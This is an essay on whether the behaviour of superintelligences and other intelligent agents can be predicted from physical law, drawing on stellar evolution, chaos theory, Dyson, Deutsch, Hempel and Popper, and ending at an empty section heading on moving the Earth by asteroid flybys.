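# Whether the behaviour of superintelligences can be predicted from natural law

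## What is being asked, and the ideas it needs

In about five billion years the Sun will become a red giant, a big, cool star, according to NASA's *All About the Sun*. Astronomers predict this by working out what a ball of gas of a certain mass and composition does when the hydrogen in its core runs out. Their model doesn't address whether, at any time in those five billion years, some intelligent being will have both the means and the wish to interfere. The general question is whether the laws of physics and the present state of the world are enough to predict what very capable minds will do.

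The astronomical side of the question is well understood. Physical eschatology, a branch of astrophysics, studies the far future of stars, galaxies and the universe. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated guide to the literature, describes the Sun's departure from its present hydrogen-burning stage as a well-established part of stellar theory. Schröder and Smith (2008) computed the stages of the Sun's future in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*. The Sun is now 4.58 billion years old and brightens by about 1% every 110 million years. It will start to swell substantially at an age of about 10 billion years. In 7.59 billion years, it will reach 256 times its present radius, which is more than the Earth's present distance from the Sun.

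Astronomers disagree about what then happens to the Earth. Schröder and Smith found that the Sun swallows it about 500,000 years before the peak. *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases* (Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin, 2026) uses a newer model of the tides that the Earth raises on the Sun, and in its main calculation the Earth survives. The result depends on how fast the ageing Sun sheds gas, which nobody knows well. Two estimates for a similar star, L2 Puppis, differ by a factor of about eighty. Better telescopes could narrow that gap, but they would not help with the person in the audience.

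Schröder and Smith did notice that person's question, and calculated that the Earth would escape if something first raised its orbital angular momentum by 8%. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, simulated the Sun's evolution twice, once undisturbed and once with a civilisation removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of gas a year, about an eighth of the Sun's mass over 5.1 billion years. The undisturbed Sun reached the peak of its first giant stage at an age of 12.3 billion years, the other at 14.8 billion. The engineering is speculative, and Harry doubts that anyone could maintain the necessary swarm of mirrors for so long. The intervention also only delays the red giant. But the two simulations use the same physics and differ only in the rate of mass removal. Harry set that rate by assuming that the civilisation's purpose was to prolong life as much as possible,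 and took the value from an earlier estimate.

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time without end* (1979) that nobody can calculate the universe's long-range future in detail without taking life and intelligence into account. David Deutsch, also a physicist, has argued the same about the stars.

A superintelligence is a mind, artificial or not, that far exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. The question matters most for such minds because they would have the most power over matter and human forecasters have no experience of them. Natural law here means a law of physics, such as the law of gravitation, not the moral and legal doctrine of the same name. Attributing behaviour to natural law means holding that physical laws and earlier physical conditions determine it, with no further premise about aims. Everyone attributes the fall of a stone to natural law. Most people also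 attribute the swelling of the Sun to it, but they assume, without saying so, that nothing outside the model interferes. Anyone who attributes the conduct of a superintelligence to natural law is claiming that physics can also determine whether anything will interfere.

Philosophers disagree about what a law of physics is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* sets out the main positions. Many scientists talk as if laws make things happen. Followers of David Hume take laws to be the neatest summary of everything that does happen, including human actions. A third group denies that any universal, exceptionless laws exist. An astronomer can use the same equations to forecast what the Sun will do on any of these views.

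### Laplace's intelligence

Laplace made the strongest claim for prediction from natural law in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that could do the mathematics. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", past or future.

Laplace's evidence was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb it and put its closest approach to the Sun at the beginning of April 1759, a prediction that Laplace counted as confirmed. He thought the path of a single molecule of air was as regular as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them came from human ignorance.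 Probability, for him, was partly a measure of that ignorance. He gave the example of three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. The contents of the urns stay the same, but the chance that a ball from the third urn is black changes with what we know. It is one third at first, one half once we learn that the first urn holds white balls, and a certainty once we learn that the second does too.

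Laplace included minds in his determinism, arguing that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it. The intelligence he imagined would therefore know the answer to the question from the audience as well as the future radius of the Sun. He also remarked that people used to pray for deliverance from droughts and comets, but that nobody prayed for the Sun and planets to stop in their courses, because observation had soon shown such prayers to be futile. The motions of the heavens were his standard example of something no will can affect. One can give up that assumption, as Harry does, and keep the rest of Laplace's view.

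The picture combines two ideas that need to be kept separate, determinism and predictability. Determinism is the thesis that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every other time. *Determinism and Indeterminism*, a reference article, calls the core of this thesis "unique evolution", meaning that a given state always has the same continuation. This can be true even if nobody knows what the continuation is. An outcome is predictable if some actual predictor can work it out before it happens. Laplace got from determinism to predictability by imagining a predictor without limits.

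Even a deterministic world can be unpredictable to everyone inside it, and that includes any real predictor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematical work of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries showed that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict its actual future. Collecting the data is no easier. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman named Mary stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The starlight entered the solar system only a day before, so a complete description of the solar system a month earlier would not have been enough to predict what she did. Predicting it would require the state of everything within a light-month. By the same reasoning, a strict forecast for five billion years requires the state of everything within five billion light-years, before accounting for the expansion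 of space.

Conversely, an indeterministic world can be very predictable in bulk. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, whether two particular nuclei in the Sun's core fuse at a given moment is a matter of chance. But so many pairs fuse each second that the chances average out, and Schröder and Smith can calculate the Sun's brightness billions of years ahead without tracking individual pairs.

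Determinism is in doubt as well as predictability. Some versions of quantum theory, named after the physicist David Bohm, are deterministic, while Newton's mechanics, which inspired Laplace, may not be. The philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a certain shape. Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction. Some philosophers reply that the dome is not a proper Newtonian system. Astronomers have forecast the Sun's future without settling whether physics is deterministic. Whether determinism leaves room for free will is a separate dispute, which also doesn't need to be settled before we can study prediction.

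### Chaos and the Lyapunov time

Chaos, the exponential growth of small differences in a system's starting state, is the most common reason why a deterministic system can't be predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an idealised, frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle fixed to it. If a player shoots the ball twice in very slightly different directions, bounces off the straight cushions hardly widen the gap between the two paths, but each bounce off the obstacle multiplies it. After several bounces off the obstacle, the paths are unrelated, even though every bounce follows Newton's laws exactly.

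If d₀ is the difference between two starting states and d(t) the difference after a time t, then

d(t) = d₀ · exp(t/τ)

where τ is the Lyapunov time, the time in which a small difference grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The formula holds while the difference is still small compared with the system as a whole.

Exponential error growth severely limits long forecasts. Suppose that τ, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, is one second for the billiard table, and that the player knows the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre. The error grows a millionfold, to a metre, in about 14 seconds (the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8), and by then the forecast is worthless. An instrument a thousand times finer extends the limit to about 21 seconds, and each further thousandfold improvement adds only another seven. A superintelligence with better instruments than ours could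 forecast further ahead, but it would gain just as little from each improvement.

How much chaos matters depends on what one wants to know. If someone records every 30 seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in, the list looks random. It looks far from random if they instead divide the table into two-centimetre squares and record the ball's square ten times a second, because the ball has little time between records to stray from its expected path.

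### Predicting a chess program

Chaos and missing data make it hard to predict a system from a physical description. Predictions can also start from other kinds of description, and a computer chess program is a simple example for comparing them.

One can predict a chess computer's move by simulating its circuits. Someone with a complete record of the machine's voltages and memory could work forward from the laws of electricity to the move, because engineers build computers so that the same starting state gives the same result unless a part fails. The forecast is exact, covers blunders as well as good moves, and does not require knowing that the machine is playing chess. But it does require the complete state, and it is useful only if the simulation finishes before the program moves.

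A forecaster who cannot look inside a machine can still put a limit on its speed. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so two parts of a machine 30 centimetres apart cannot pass messages back and forth more than half a billion times a second, whatever the design. Arithmetic about the game also rules out some behaviour. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides, means about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ lines of play. A machine that checked a hundred million lines a second would need some 320 days to go through them all, so it cannot do so in three minutes. This is true of every program on that machine, but it does not predict which move a program will choose, and good programs skip most of the lines anyway.

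One can also predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win. If the program can take an unprotected queen without losing anything, an observer who knows nothing about electronics will predict that it does so, and will usually be right. This forecast requires by far the least work, but it rests entirely on the assumption about the goal. If the owner has set the program to lose, so as to encourage a child, it will leave the queen alone, even though the machine and the laws of physics are the same.

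The pattern of charge in the memory has changed. The program's goal is part of its physical state, so a full simulation, or Laplace's intelligence, could predict the move correctly without using the idea of a goal. But the goal is not part of the laws, and someone who knows only the laws and a rough description of the machine (its size, temperature and power supply) cannot work it out. Astronomers have this kind of rough description of the Sun and its surroundings. A superintelligence that does not exist yet has no memory to copy, so a forecaster has only its limits and goals to work with.

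Quantum chance does not help here. If the program chooses between equally good moves by reading a counter of radioactive decays, then on the usual reading of quantum mechanics even a complete physical record yields only odds for each of those moves. The observer who assumed that the program wants to win still expects it to take the queen, and still cannot say which of the equally good moves it will choose. The odds of a decay do not show whether the program is set to win or to lose. Chance in the makeup of a future mind might likewise leave open whether that mind interferes with the Sun, but it would not show what the mind wants.

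## Why the future of the stars depends on what intelligent beings choose

Dyson made his claim about the far future in lectures at New York University in the autumn of 1978. He was responding to the physicist Steven Weinberg, whose book *The First Three Minutes* has 150 pages on the beginning of the universe and five on its future. Weinberg had remarked that the better we seem to understand the universe, the more pointless it seems. Dyson thought physicists should take the remote future as seriously as they had learned to take the remote past, and that they would then have to talk about purposes.

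Dyson reasoned that if a detailed forecast has to include life and intelligence, someone has to work out what they can do, which raises philosophical questions. Anyone asking how intelligent beings might steer the universe for their own purposes also has to consider what those purposes may be. Dyson knew that many scientists would object. The biologist Jacques Monod had called any mixing of knowledge with values "unlawful, forbidden". Dyson blamed the taboo on the nineteenth-century quarrel between evolutionary biologists and churchmen, and saw no reason for physicists to keep observing it.

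In 1978 astronomers did not know whether the universe would expand forever or collapse. In a collapsing universe, the background radiation would eventually become hot enough to destroy everything. Dyson asked whether intelligent beings could keep part of such a universe expanding by turning matter into radiation and directing the flow of energy on a cosmic scale, but he did not know the answer. Observations since the late 1990s point to endless expansion, so the problem is no longer pressing, but Dyson was evidently willing to consider that even the fate of space might depend on what intelligent beings chose to do.

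### A universe left to itself

Dyson's second lecture nevertheless deals with a universe "undisturbed by effects of life and intelligence". One of its calculations estimates how long a planet will stay with its star before another star passes close enough to pull it away. The average time is

T = 1 / (ρVσ)

where ρ is the number of stars in a given volume of space, V their typical speed relative to one another, and σ the size of the target that a passing star has to hit. For the Earth and the Sun, Dyson took ρ as 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ per cubic kilometre, V as 50 kilometres a second and σ as 2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. The result is about 10¹⁵ years, or a million billion. The formula treats stars as objects that drift about and meet by accident. It has no term for a civilisation that sees the other star coming and does something about it.

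Such a calculation is still useful, even to someone who agrees with everything in the first lecture, because it sets deadlines for intervention. Dyson found that the longest-lived stars burn out within about 10¹⁴ years and that a galaxy loses most of its stars after about 10¹⁹ years, so beings who want starlight after 10¹⁴ years will have to arrange for it themselves. The calculation also provides a baseline for measuring how much an intervention changed. Dyson used it in both ways. In his later lectures, he asks whether life could survive in this cooling universe, given an assumed law for how living things adapt to the cold, and whether distant societies could stay in touch.

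Dyson's calculation also rests on other assumptions, and he had different grounds for each. He assumed that the laws of physics do not change. Ore from a natural nuclear reactor that ran in Gabon two billion years ago supported this, because it showed that nuclear and electrical forces cannot have drifted by more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. He also assumed that physicists already know the laws that matter for the remote future, and admitted that no experiment could support this. His largest doubt was about his assumption that the proton is perfectly stable. If it decays, all matter will eventually dissolve into radiation. By the time the lectures were in print, he had to add a note about a spate of new papers in which the proton does decay. Dyson did not believe his assumption that there is no life, but made it so that he could do the rest of the calculation.

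### Deutsch's argument about the Sun

Deutsch made a similar case about a single star in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). In chapter 8 he argues against the view that life is too small to matter in the universe at large, and quotes Stephen Hawking's description of the human race as "just a chemical scum on a moderate-sized planet". Deutsch answered that mass is a poor guide to effect. All the people in the world in the third century BC weighed about ten million tonnes, and some of them built the Great Wall of China, which weighs about three hundred million. Plants produced all the oxygen in the atmosphere, about a thousand trillion tonnes. He argued that living things can have such large effects because of the knowledge they carry, and he counted the information in genes as knowledge.

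He then turned to the Sun. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Known physics gives no reason to think that removing matter from the Sun is impossible, and removing enough would change how the Sun develops.
2. Our descendants have several billion years in which to learn how to do it.
3. Whether anyone does it will depend on what they know by then and how they choose to use it.
4. So any forecast for the Sun also takes a position, stated or not, on what becomes of life on Earth and above all on what people come to know.

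The first premise is weaker than it may look. Deutsch conceded that present technology is far too weak for the job, and claimed only that no known law forbids it. The examples of the Great Wall and the oxygen do not prove that the job is feasible either. Harry's imagined civilisation would have to lift more than 40,000 times the mass of the Earth out of the Sun's gravity, and we would need to calculate whether anyone could find the energy for that. If the second premise is true, there is time for the attempt, but it could still fail.

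Deutsch included both knowledge and choice in the third premise because descendants who knew how to control the Sun might still prefer to emigrate or to refrigerate the Earth. Others might alter the Sun long before it threatened anyone, to use its energy more efficiently or to mine it for building material. So knowing that our descendants will want to survive is not enough to predict what they will do to the Sun.

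Deutsch concluded that the colour of the Sun in ten billion years depends on politics, the outcomes of wars and how people treat their children, but not on the geology of Venus or the craters of the Moon. He meant this as a claim about what the outcome depends on, which can be true even if nobody can predict the outcome. He expected our descendants to control the Sun eventually, for reasons he gave in a later chapter, but his argument does not require this.

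A little arithmetic shows what "taking a position" involves. Let q be the probability that the Sun becomes a red giant if nobody interferes, and p the probability that somebody prevents it. Then the probability that it becomes a red giant is

q × (1 − p)

Stellar theory gives a value for q that is very close to 1. Suppose q is 0.999 and a forecaster puts p at 0.01. The answer is then 0.989. If astronomers perfected their theory and raised q to exactly 1, the answer would rise only to 0.99. Almost all the doubt in the forecast comes from p, which a better theory of stars would not reduce, and a forecaster who leaves p out is in effect assuming that it is zero.

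### If nobody ever interferes

Even people who expect humanity to have little or no effect on the stars need a theory of human affairs to make that astronomical prediction. Deutsch considered the possibilities that humanity may destroy itself in the next few centuries, or may survive only by giving up the kind of technology that could alter a star. He replied that this pessimism does not follow from the laws of physics or any other fundamental principle. The people who hold it argue from human affairs, for instance from the idea that scientific knowledge has outrun moral knowledge.

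This is logically correct, but it doesn't make p any larger. If humanity dies out next century and nobody else ever comes near, the Sun will swell on schedule, and astronomers who ignored politics will have been right. Deutsch's reply shows that they were assuming that no capable agents would be around. To show that agents will matter, he needs evidence that someone is reasonably likely to have both the means and the wish to alter the Sun's future.

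Physics alone could predict human extinction only if it came from a catastrophe that no knowledge could avert. Deutsch remarked that a large solar flare enveloping the Earth would sterilise it at once, without any noticeable effect on the Sun. But whether a flare would end humanity depends on whether people had learned to predict flares, shelter from them or live somewhere else, so a forecaster would still have to judge what people will know.

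Deutsch also replied that the pessimist has to be right about every civilisation. If any intelligent life in any galaxy survives for billions of years, he argued, then life matters to the development of the universe as a whole. A large number of civilisations would strengthen his argument. If 10,000 civilisations each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of altering a star, the probability that none of them ever did so would be about 1 in 22,000. But nobody knows how many civilisations there are, and Deutsch granted that observations were consistent with there being none beyond the solar system. The chances may not be independent either, since whatever stops one civilisation might stop them all. A civilisation can also survive for billions of years and still leave its star alone, and civilisations in other galaxies have little bearing on the future of our Sun.

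The argument would fail if someone proved either that no agent, whatever it knows, could alter a star, or that every agent able to alter one would make the same choice. In the second case, a physicist could include that choice in the model without considering politics.

### Agents are physical too

In *Entropy and Eschatology* (2002), Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who also compiled the *Resource Letter*, drew on Dyson's claim about what kind of science physical eschatology is. He argued that the subject becomes a study of open systems once intentional action is included, even though the universe looks like the perfect closed system, since nothing outside can disturb it. In physics, an open system normally exchanges matter or energy with its surroundings. Intelligent beings are inside the universe, so "open" needs a different reading here. They are outside the physicist's model of the universe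 because, as Ćirković noted, scientists know almost nothing about the physics of intelligence.

Ćirković wrote in *Forecast for the Next Eon* that a universe containing intelligent life has an essentially different future from one without it, and a future different from its own past. This makes the past a poor guide to what will happen to the stars. Astronomers have tested their theories on a past in which, as far as anyone can tell, life never altered a star, so their success is no evidence that they can go on leaving life out. Leaving life out already fails on a smaller scale. Living things, mostly microbes and plants, which make no plans, have kept the Earth's atmosphere far from chemical equilibrium for billions of years, and a chemist who calculated its composition without them would get the wrong gases.

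When Ćirković tried to put intelligent beings into his own forecast, he had to assume a motive for them. His conjecture is that a civilisation tends, other things being equal, to maximise its total number of observer-moments, meaning short stretches of a single observer's experience. He wrote the total as

Θ = ∫ N(t) σ(t) dt

where N(t) is the number of observers alive at time t, σ(t) is the average density of their observer-moments (a different σ from Dyson's), and the integral runs over the civilisation's whole lifetime. Cosmology limits when that lifetime can begin and end, and the available energy limits how large N can be. The actual value of N below that ceiling depends on what Ćirković called sociological factors, which he left out. He described the conjecture itself as highly uncertain. Physics gives him the ceiling, and the assumption about motive does the rest.

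A determinist will object to the idea of an open system. Engineers are made of atoms, as are the instruments they might one day use to drain the Sun. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world today already fix whether anyone will drain it. On this view, physics already includes the agents, so their choices add nothing further.

Neither Dyson nor Deutsch needs to deny this. Deutsch accepted that the predictions of biology reduce in principle to those of physics, meaning that they follow logically from physical theory even if the computation is too large for anyone ever to perform. The objection supports determinism but doesn't help the astronomer, who usually starts from the Sun's mass, composition and age rather than the complete state of the world. A vast number of complete states fit the same three figures. The descendants of people now alive drain the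 Sun in some of these states but not in others, and a forecaster who has only the three figures cannot tell which state is the actual one.

Suppose Laplace's intelligence did the full calculation. It would have to work through every brain and every war between now and then, because those are among the physical events that decide what happens to the Sun. Its forecast for the Sun would therefore contain a forecast of human history. This agrees with Deutsch's conclusion that predicting the Sun's future requires taking a position on the future of knowledge, although the intelligence would calculate that position and we have to guess. The determinist is right that minds can change a star without breaking any law of physics, and an argument that needed them to break one would be bad.

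### What a prediction about the Sun assumes

Deutsch wrote that if our descendants save themselves by altering the Sun, the present theory of stellar evolution, as applied to the Sun, "gives entirely the wrong answer". This would not refute the theory, for reasons the philosopher Carl Hempel worked out. His paper *Provisoes* (1988) examined the assumptions that a scientific prediction needs but that scientists generally leave unstated. One of his examples is a bar magnet broken in two. If the halves are hung from threads close together, they should swing into line with each other. But a strong magnetic field from elsewhere or a draught could turn them both another way. The theory of magnetism does not guarantee the absence of either, so the prediction needs a proviso that nothing else disturbs the magnets.

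Astronomy needs provisos too. To predict how two stars will orbit each other, an astronomer combines Newton's theory, T, with a description of the stars at one time, S₁, and derives a description of them at a later time, S₂. Hempel wrote the full inference as

(P and S₁ and T) → S₂

where P is the proviso that nothing affects the motion of the stars except what S₁ describes. He noted that P has to exclude friction, magnetism and the pressure of light, as well as "any telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". It requires the description to be complete, which is more than using all the evidence available. An astronomer can use every observation made so far and still be wrong because of a machine that nobody has built yet.

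Now let T be the theory of stars, S₁ the description of the Sun's present condition and S₂ the prediction that it will become a red giant. If S₂ turns out to be false, then at least one of P, S₁ and T is false. If engineers have been removing gas, P is false. The theory remains as good as it was, and an astronomer who adds the rate of removal to the description can use it to calculate what the altered Sun will do, as Harry's second simulation does. Deutsch compared a mistake about intelligent life in the Galaxy to a mistake about the mass of the hydrogen atom, but in Hempel's scheme a wrong mass is an error in the physics, whereas overlooking the engineers is an error about the circumstances.

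Lange (1993) drew a dilemma about provisos from Hempel's article, which the philosophers John Earman and John Roberts discuss in their reply to it. Many statements that we accept as laws appear to be either false or empty. For example, "the Sun will become a red giant" is false if somebody prevents it, while "the Sun will become a red giant unless something prevents it" seems to mean only that it will happen unless it doesn't. Hempel's answer for the two stars was that the proviso can be put in Newton's terms, as the statement that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. A similar proviso for the Sun would be that it loses gas only through the processes in the model, which is a definite claim that future astronomers could find false.

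Scientists could also abuse provisos, since anyone who blames a broken one whenever a prediction fails can protect any theory. Hempel warned against making this a general policy, but he described a case in which it was justified. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and then found Neptune. In a later dispute about the electron, Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on oil drops and found that they were all multiples of one smallest charge, while Felix Ehrenhaft found smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or a weakening battery had disturbed Ehrenhaft's drops. Physicists came to agree with Millikan, although nobody ever fully explained the discrepancy. By the same standard, an astronomer who blames engineers for a star of the wrong colour needs independent evidence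 that they exist, as there was for Neptune.

Hempel rejected the idea of replacing the proviso with a probability, which would give the forecaster the missing p. The theory of magnetism contains no figure for how often draughts disturb hanging magnets, because draughts are not part of its subject. Stellar theory likewise does not cover intelligent beings. Earman and Roberts held that once philosophers clear away the confusions, the remaining problem is scientific, not philosophical. That seems right for the Sun, since whether anyone will remove its gas is a question of fact, though astronomers have to look outside astronomy for the answer.

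### Whether anyone can predict the growth of knowledge

If the future of the Sun depends on what people will know, predicting it requires predicting the growth of knowledge, which Karl Popper argued is impossible. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) criticises the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its course. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper said in the preface that the book showed only that this approach was a poor method, and that he had since found a strict refutation. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

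The second premise is most convincing when it concerns the content of discoveries. Anyone who could state today a theory that will first be thought of in 2300 would already have the theory. For example, Deutsch recalled that a century ago nobody knew what powered the Sun, and that the best physics of the time implied it could not have been shining for more than a hundred million years. Geologists and palaeontologists already knew from fossils that it must have been shining for at least a billion. Any forecast of the Sun's remaining life would have been wrong, however carefully physicists applied the existing theory, because they lacked nuclear physics.

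The main criticism is that the premises don't support so strong a conclusion. Knowledge influences history, but a discovery changes little until a society has a use for it and the means to apply it, and those conditions may be easier to predict than the discovery. Some forecasts about future knowledge also don't require knowing its content. Someone in 1900 who knew no nuclear physics might still have predicted, correctly, that physicists would find out what makes the Sun shine. Deutsch made this kind of forecast himself when he said that we can't foresee our descendants' technology or wishes, yet still expected them to control the Sun. If Popper's argument ruled out every prediction that depends on future knowledge, it would rule out that one too.

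So Popper's argument shows that p is hard to estimate, but not that every estimate is worthless. It also covers only half of Deutsch's third premise, because even a complete list of our descendants' future discoveries would not include what they will want to do with them.

Popper's further condition on prediction is that even a perfect Laplacian calculator would need to know that its list of physical laws was accurate and complete. No observation can establish this. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* places the condition at the core of the assumptions that the subject has to make. Dyson met the same problem with the proton, and it affects predictions about both galaxies and minds. A forecaster who cannot say what a superintelligence will discover can still say that it will never send a signal faster than light, but only by assuming that physicists have that law right.

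## How small interventions change planets, stars and galaxies

Some of what happens in space would be unpredictable even if nobody interfered. Astronomers can calculate how bright the Sun will be in 100 million years, but not where the Earth will be in its orbit. Judging how much intelligent beings add to the difficulty requires knowing how accurate forecasts would be without them.

### The planets left to themselves

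Newton expected the planets' pulls on one another to make their orbits more and more irregular "till this system wants a reformation", meaning until it needed repair. Laplace seemed to settle the question in 1776, when he showed with the approximate methods of his day that these pulls do not make a planet's average distance from the Sun drift.

In 1989, the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the inner planets, from Mercury to Mars, move chaotically, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. As Laskar (2012) explains in *Is the Solar System stable?*, he replaced the equations for the planets' motion with equations for the slow change in the shape of their orbits, which let him calculate in steps of 500 years instead of half a day. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the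 Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years.

If T is the time in millions of years and d₀ the starting error, Laskar's figures amount to

d(T) = d₀ · 10^(T/10)

With d₀ at 15 metres and T at 100, the error is 15 × 10¹⁰ metres, which is the 150 million kilometres. As on the billiard table, finer measurement gains little, since making the initial error a thousand times smaller delays this by only 30 million years. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) estimates that an initial error of one centimetre takes 90 to 150 million years to reach the same size, and the formula gives 132 million.

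After 100 million years, astronomers can no longer predict where the Earth will be on its orbit, but they can still say a good deal about the orbit itself. Laskar and his colleague Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, all consistent with what astronomers know of the planets today. In 99% of them the planets carried on much as they do now. In the other 1% Mercury's orbit became very elongated, and Mercury often collided with Venus or the Sun. In one run the orbits of all four inner planets became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then computed 201 variations of that run. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them and Venus hit the Earth in 18. Scientific American's *When 14 Billion Years Just Isn't Enough Time* adds that over a trillion years such collisions would become highly probable.

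Those simulations left out every star except the Sun. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, estimated that about 19 stars pass within one parsec (3.26 light-years) of the Sun every million years. They simulated the next five billion years a thousand times with passing stars at full mass and a thousand times with those stars' masses cut to a thousandth. Within each set, the planets' starting positions differed by no more than two centimetres. At least one planet was lost in five of the full-mass runs and in one of the reduced-mass runs. In one of the five, a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass came within 55 AU of the Sun (55 times the Earth's distance), and all four inner planets eventually collided with something or left the solar system.

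Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, so Kaib and Raymond ran further sets of simulations in which every solar system met an unusually strong stellar encounter, one with a 5% chance of happening in five billion years. They concluded that passing stars make Mercury's orbit 50 to 80% more likely to become unstable. The Earth has about a 0.2% chance of colliding with another planet or being thrown out of the solar system. Pluto, which earlier studies had found completely stable over this period, has about a 5% chance of losing its stable orbit.

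The earlier forecasts assumed that nothing outside the solar system disturbs it, which is a proviso in Hempel's sense, and this assumption was false. Kaib and Raymond could replace it with a probability because astronomers have counted the nearby stars and measured their speeds. Nobody has a similar count of engineers who might disturb the solar system, so the probability that they will can't be estimated in the same way.

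### Black holes and colliding galaxies

Chaos can also make a system unpredictable at any precision that has physical meaning. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) simulates three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. Eventually, one of them usually escapes and leaves the other two as a pair. The simulations ran forward from 1,212 starting arrangements until the escape, and then backward. If the calculation was accurate enough, the three bodies returned to where they had started.

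At the precision of an ordinary computer, about half the calculations failed this test. Extra digits helped, but very slowly. The fraction f that failed at a relative accuracy ε followed the rule

log₁₀ f = 0.029 · log₁₀ ε + 0.15

Boekholt and colleagues applied the formula to three black holes about a parsec apart, each a million times as heavy as the Sun. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths. The Planck length is some 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which physicists doubt that the ordinary idea of position still applies. Putting 10⁻⁵¹ into the formula gives an f of about 0.05, so predicting up to 5% of such triples would require knowing their starting positions more precisely than the Planck length. The researchers called these triples fundamentally unpredictable.

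The figure applies to black holes that fall from rest and obey Newton's law of gravity, and it may differ for other starting conditions. Not every triple is sensitive to small changes. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports regular regions among the chaotic ones at every scale its simulations reached. A tiny shift inside a regular region leaves the outcome unchanged.

For colliding galaxies, the more pressing difficulty is measurement. The Milky Way and its large neighbour Andromeda are approaching each other, and *The Collision Between The Milky Way And Andromeda* (Cox and Loeb, 2007) found that they would probably collide within the Sun's lifetime. The Sun would most likely end up in the outskirts of the merged galaxy, about 100,000 light-years or more from its centre. Later work treated the merger as certain.

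Sawala, Delhomelle and colleagues (2024), in *Apocalypse When?*, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying the galaxies' masses, distances and speeds within the measurement errors, and included two smaller galaxies that pull on the large ones. The Milky Way and Andromeda merged within ten billion years in only slightly more than half of the runs. The result depends heavily on Andromeda's sideways speed, which astronomers infer from tiny shifts in the positions of its stars. Sawala and colleagues used a most likely value of 76 kilometres a second. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System*, ran the same code with a corrected measurement of about 47 kilometres a second, and the probability of a merger rose to 90%, with a median date 6.5 billion years from now. They still consider the outcome uncertain, because speeds within their measurement's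 margin of error give probabilities from 65% to 100%.

### A shift of fifteen metres

Suppose an astronomer forecasts the Earth's motion, knowing its position to a millimetre and everything else perfectly. By the formula for error growth, the forecast should hold for about 140 million years. If somebody then moves the Earth 15 metres along its orbit, a distance it normally covers in half a millisecond, the forecast becomes useless after 100 million years. The formula also applies to unintended shifts, so meteorites and rocket launches eventually spoil the forecast too.

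Sending a planet to a chosen place is far harder than spoiling a forecast of where it will be. In 1994 Laskar showed what small shifts could do if chosen by someone who knew their consequences. He simulated the planets for 500 million years, then continued the simulation in five versions, one unchanged and four with a planet moved by 15 metres. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008), which repeats the experiment, identifies the planet as the Earth. Laskar kept the version in which Mercury's orbit became most elongated, stopped it near the point of greatest elongation and branched again from there. After 13 rounds, which covered less than 3.5 billion years and involved shifts totalling at most 195 metres, Mercury's orbit was elongated enough to allow a collision with Venus.

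Laskar also tried the method on Venus, the Earth and Mars, but could not construct a collision for any of them. Small shifts can only lead to futures that gravity allows, so some futures may be impossible to bring about this way.

A real engineer could not copy the experiment, because they have only one solar system and would need to know in advance where each shift leads. Laskar could compute all five versions and then choose. Errors in the Earth's predicted position grow tenfold every 10 million years, so to forecast it 500 million years ahead, the engineer would have to know the Earth's position today to about 10⁻³⁹ metres, which is far below the Planck length.

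The alternative is to predict less far ahead and correct more often. Engineers who wanted to keep the Earth to a timetable could measure its position to within 15 metres every ten million years. An error of 15 metres would grow to 150 by the next measurement. They would then push the Earth back to within 15 metres of the timetable, and the error would start growing again from there. It would never exceed 150 metres, however many billions of years they continued. If they measured and corrected every million years, it would never exceed about 19 metres.

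This arithmetic tracks a single number. Real engineers would have to correct the Earth's velocity as well as its position, and monitor the other planets, whose errors affect the Earth's. But the principle is the same as in balancing a broom on one's palm. Nobody can predict which way an unattended broom will fall, but a person can keep it upright without that prediction by moving their hand before it tips too far.

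### Moving the Earth by asteroid flybys

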